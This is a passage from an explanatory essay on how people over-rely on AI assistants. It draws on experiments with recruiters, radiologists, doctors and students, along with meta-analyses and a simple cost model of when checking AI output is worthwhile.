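| 95% | No | 95% | $0.50 |
| 98% | No | 98% | $0.20 |

When the assistant improves from 86% to 90%, the share of wrong answers that get through rises from 3.5% to 10%. Final accuracy doesn't return to its earlier peak until the assistant alone is right about 96.7% of the time.

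The user is still better off at every step, because the time they save is worth more to them than the extra mistakes cost them. People who depend on the answers but don't do the checking are worse off. If each mistake also costs a patient or client $50, the total cost per answer rises from $3.10 to $6.00 when the assistant improves from 86% to 90% accuracy.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, proved a more general version of this result. In his model, an AI gives a signal that is stronger in some cases than in others, and a person can find the right answer with certainty by making an effort they would rather avoid. People make the effort only when the signal leaves them in enough doubt. With a useless AI they always make it, and with a perfect one they never need to, so decisions are perfect at both extremes and worse in between. Effort rarely guarantees the right answer in real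 life, and Dell'Acqua notes that without this assumption, decisions made with a useless AI would be less accurate but could still get worse as the AI improved. A less accurate assistant could therefore be the better one to work with, like the chess engines that were weaker alone but won more with a weak partner.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each. They had to pick candidates for a software job purely on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that included a maths test, so each decision had a right answer. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

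He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three versions of it, and told them roughly how accurate their version was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each. The results below come from the other 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Advice followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
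| No AI | 72.3% | | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 |
| 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent far longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, and the difference is too large to be chance. But the paper's title is slightly misleading, because recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI. The worse AI seems to have made people work harder, perhaps because they kept trying to decide when to believe it.

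The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The recruiters with the worse AI led by one point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). They also led by 7.37 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale that took their confidence into account, a borderline result (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also points out that recruiters read that the better AI had made "a few mistakes" and the worse one "some mistakes", so the wording may have affected how hard people worked.

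Most of the pattern came from the 72% of recruiters who said they had considerable experience. Compared with similar recruiters who had no AI, they gained 3.1 points with the worse AI and 1.0 with the better one. Less experienced recruiters gained 0.4 points with the worse AI and 2.5 with the better one. All of these differences are small enough to be noise. Experienced recruiters also gained less from perfect advice, 10.9 points compared with 16.8. Dell'Acqua attributes this to their habit of thinking for themselves, which helps when the advice is poor.

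### Wrong advice and long explanations

Experiments that plant mistakes in an assistant's output give clearer evidence that people fail to notice them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several from medicine. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

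Real systems make mistakes much less often than that, and no patient's health depended on the ratings. The weakness also applies to human advice. In another experiment, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

People can also miss things because an assistant doesn't flag them. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

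An explanation might help people catch mistakes by giving them something to check. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be right. For 179 of them, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", about nine words in all.

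Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasoning, not a meaningful difference. The models' own probabilities for their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, so the models contained useful information about their reliability that people didn't get from the explanations. Long explanations may persuade people, as tailored cover letters once did, because a person usually needs some understanding to write one.

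Some participants also answered the questions themselves after seeing the model's reply, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5 they got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model alone. The participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge, and the researchers had chosen many questions that the models were unsure about, so experts might do better.

Steyvers and colleagues also found a partial remedy. People were better at recognising wrong answers when the researchers selected cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. A user who knows which answers are doubtful can check only those, so checking is worthwhile even when most answers are right.

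### Practice, exams and fading skills

An assistant can also harm people after they stop using it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils practised it, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

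During practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers. Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than with textbooks and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group.

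*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most pupils with GPT Base simply asked it for the answer, even though it was right only 51% of the time. According to the Hechinger Report, its method was wrong on 42% of the problems and its arithmetic on 8%. The pupils with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had learned more.

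This result doesn't fit the simple model in which people stop checking because an assistant is reliable. GPT Base was unreliable, but copying its answer was easier than solving the problem, and the harm came later. A more accurate chatbot might have taught the pupils more through correct worked solutions, or made copying even more tempting.

The experiment also can't show which safeguard mattered, because GPT Tutor was limited to hints and also had the correct solutions, which reduced its mistakes. But AI help with mathematics doesn't always harm learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to get hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. The ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, and about as much as the group with human hints.

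People who already have a skill may lose some of it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced Polish doctors who look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the drop.

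If the drop is real, relying on an assistant also makes people worse at checking it. Suppose a check in the earlier example catches half of the mistakes instead of three quarters. The check then stops being worth $1 when the assistant reaches 80% accuracy instead of 86.7%, so mistakes start going unchecked earlier.

### Why breast screening went better

The best evidence that AI support can improve skilled work comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, whose final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard method, while for the other half radiologists worked with AI. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups,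 so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms. AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%.

The 80.5% and 73.8% depend on how many cancers appeared between screenings. Per 1,000 women, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers and another 1.55 appeared later, compared with 5.0 and 1.76 for standard screening. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, and the small drop in later ones could be chance. Some of the additional cancers found might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure this, or whether fewer women died.

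Even so, the radiologists did not become careless enough to cancel out the AI's benefit. One likely reason is that at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and two read the riskiest. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined how many radiologists would read it, Lund University explains.

The AI also marked suspicious areas, which a radiologist can check cheaply by looking at them. If a check in the earlier example cost 10 cents instead of $1, checking would remain worthwhile until the assistant was right 98.7% of the time.

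A written diagnosis is much harder to check. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one, so doctors can't easily tell when to accept the model's answer. The trial didn't test this, but the explanation fits the results for AI that marks possible growths during bowel examinations. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with such a system and 40.4% without it.

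Marks can't protect against a cancer that the AI misses, as the test with British readers showed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another design that could help. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score can send the case to a group discussion even if neither of them saw a problem. Because the radiologists don't know what the AI found, they have no reason to read less carefully, but this design doesn't save reading time.

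### Does the harm end once the AI is better alone?

In the example with $1 checks, final accuracy is below its earlier peak only while the assistant is right between 86.7% and 96.7% of the time. One could therefore see reduced checking as a temporary problem that ends once the assistant alone is more accurate than the pair ever was. Collins takes this view of the recruiters. With the final say, they got 74% of decisions right using the AI that would have got 85% right alone, so he would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

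Recent evidence largely supports him. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

The same researchers had found a similar loss, 0.23, in a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) shows that this average combines gains and losses. Working together improved on both the person and the AI by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together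 69%.

These averages cover very different tasks, and pairs did better at creating content than at making decisions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the 2024 loss was not detectable in the studies from 2022 and 2023, so the loss might have been disappearing. The 2026 analysis makes that less likely, but AI agents did most of its searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

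Pairs that do worse than the AI alone can't be suffering only from too little checking. If people never checked, they would do exactly as well as the AI. They must also be replacing right answers with wrong ones, which the example assumed never happens. Let a be the assistant's accuracy, k the share of its mistakes that the user corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the user spoils. Checking improves the result only if

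(1 − a) × k > a × w

If k is 75% and w is 5%, checking does more harm than good once the assistant is more than about 94% accurate.

The recruiters reached that point much earlier. Those with the 85% AI rejected 26 of every 100 recommendations. To end up with 74.4% of decisions right, they must have corrected about 8 of its 15 mistakes and overruled about 18 correct recommendations. At those rates, checking would only have improved an AI that was less than about 70% accurate. (The same calculation for the 75% AI implies that recruiters caught nearly all its mistakes, which is hard to believe, so these figures are rough.)

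The loss compared with using the AI alone also grew as the AI improved, from about zero with the 75% AI to 11 points with the 85% AI and 15 points with perfect advice. A better assistant therefore doesn't end the problem unless someone also decides that people should stop overruling it.

That decision is easy to justify for a repeated task with known answers, but somebody still has to measure the AI's accuracy and notice if it drops. Sánchez gives the example of a commercial system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of cases. Doctors could not notice this because they see one patient at a time. Regular tests on cases with known outcomes would have revealed the problem more reliably than asking each doctor to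 be more careful.

The objection also doesn't cover learning. The Turkish pupils were worse off after using an assistant that was right only half the time, but a perfect one could still leave pupils unable to solve the problems themselves. This would matter less if nobody needed the skill, but the people who test AI systems do.

Dividing a task between people and AI may work better than asking people to approve every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs did better, relative to the stronger partner alone, when each partner handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031). This comparison was exploratory, and the divided tasks may have differed from the others in other ways. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people alone. This is compatible with the findings of Steyvers and colleagues, because an explanation that makes people trust the AI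 more will help if the AI is usually better than they are.

The Swedish trial divided the work this way, but it had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from European breast-imaging specialists, cites a test in which one AI system, working alone, outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists.
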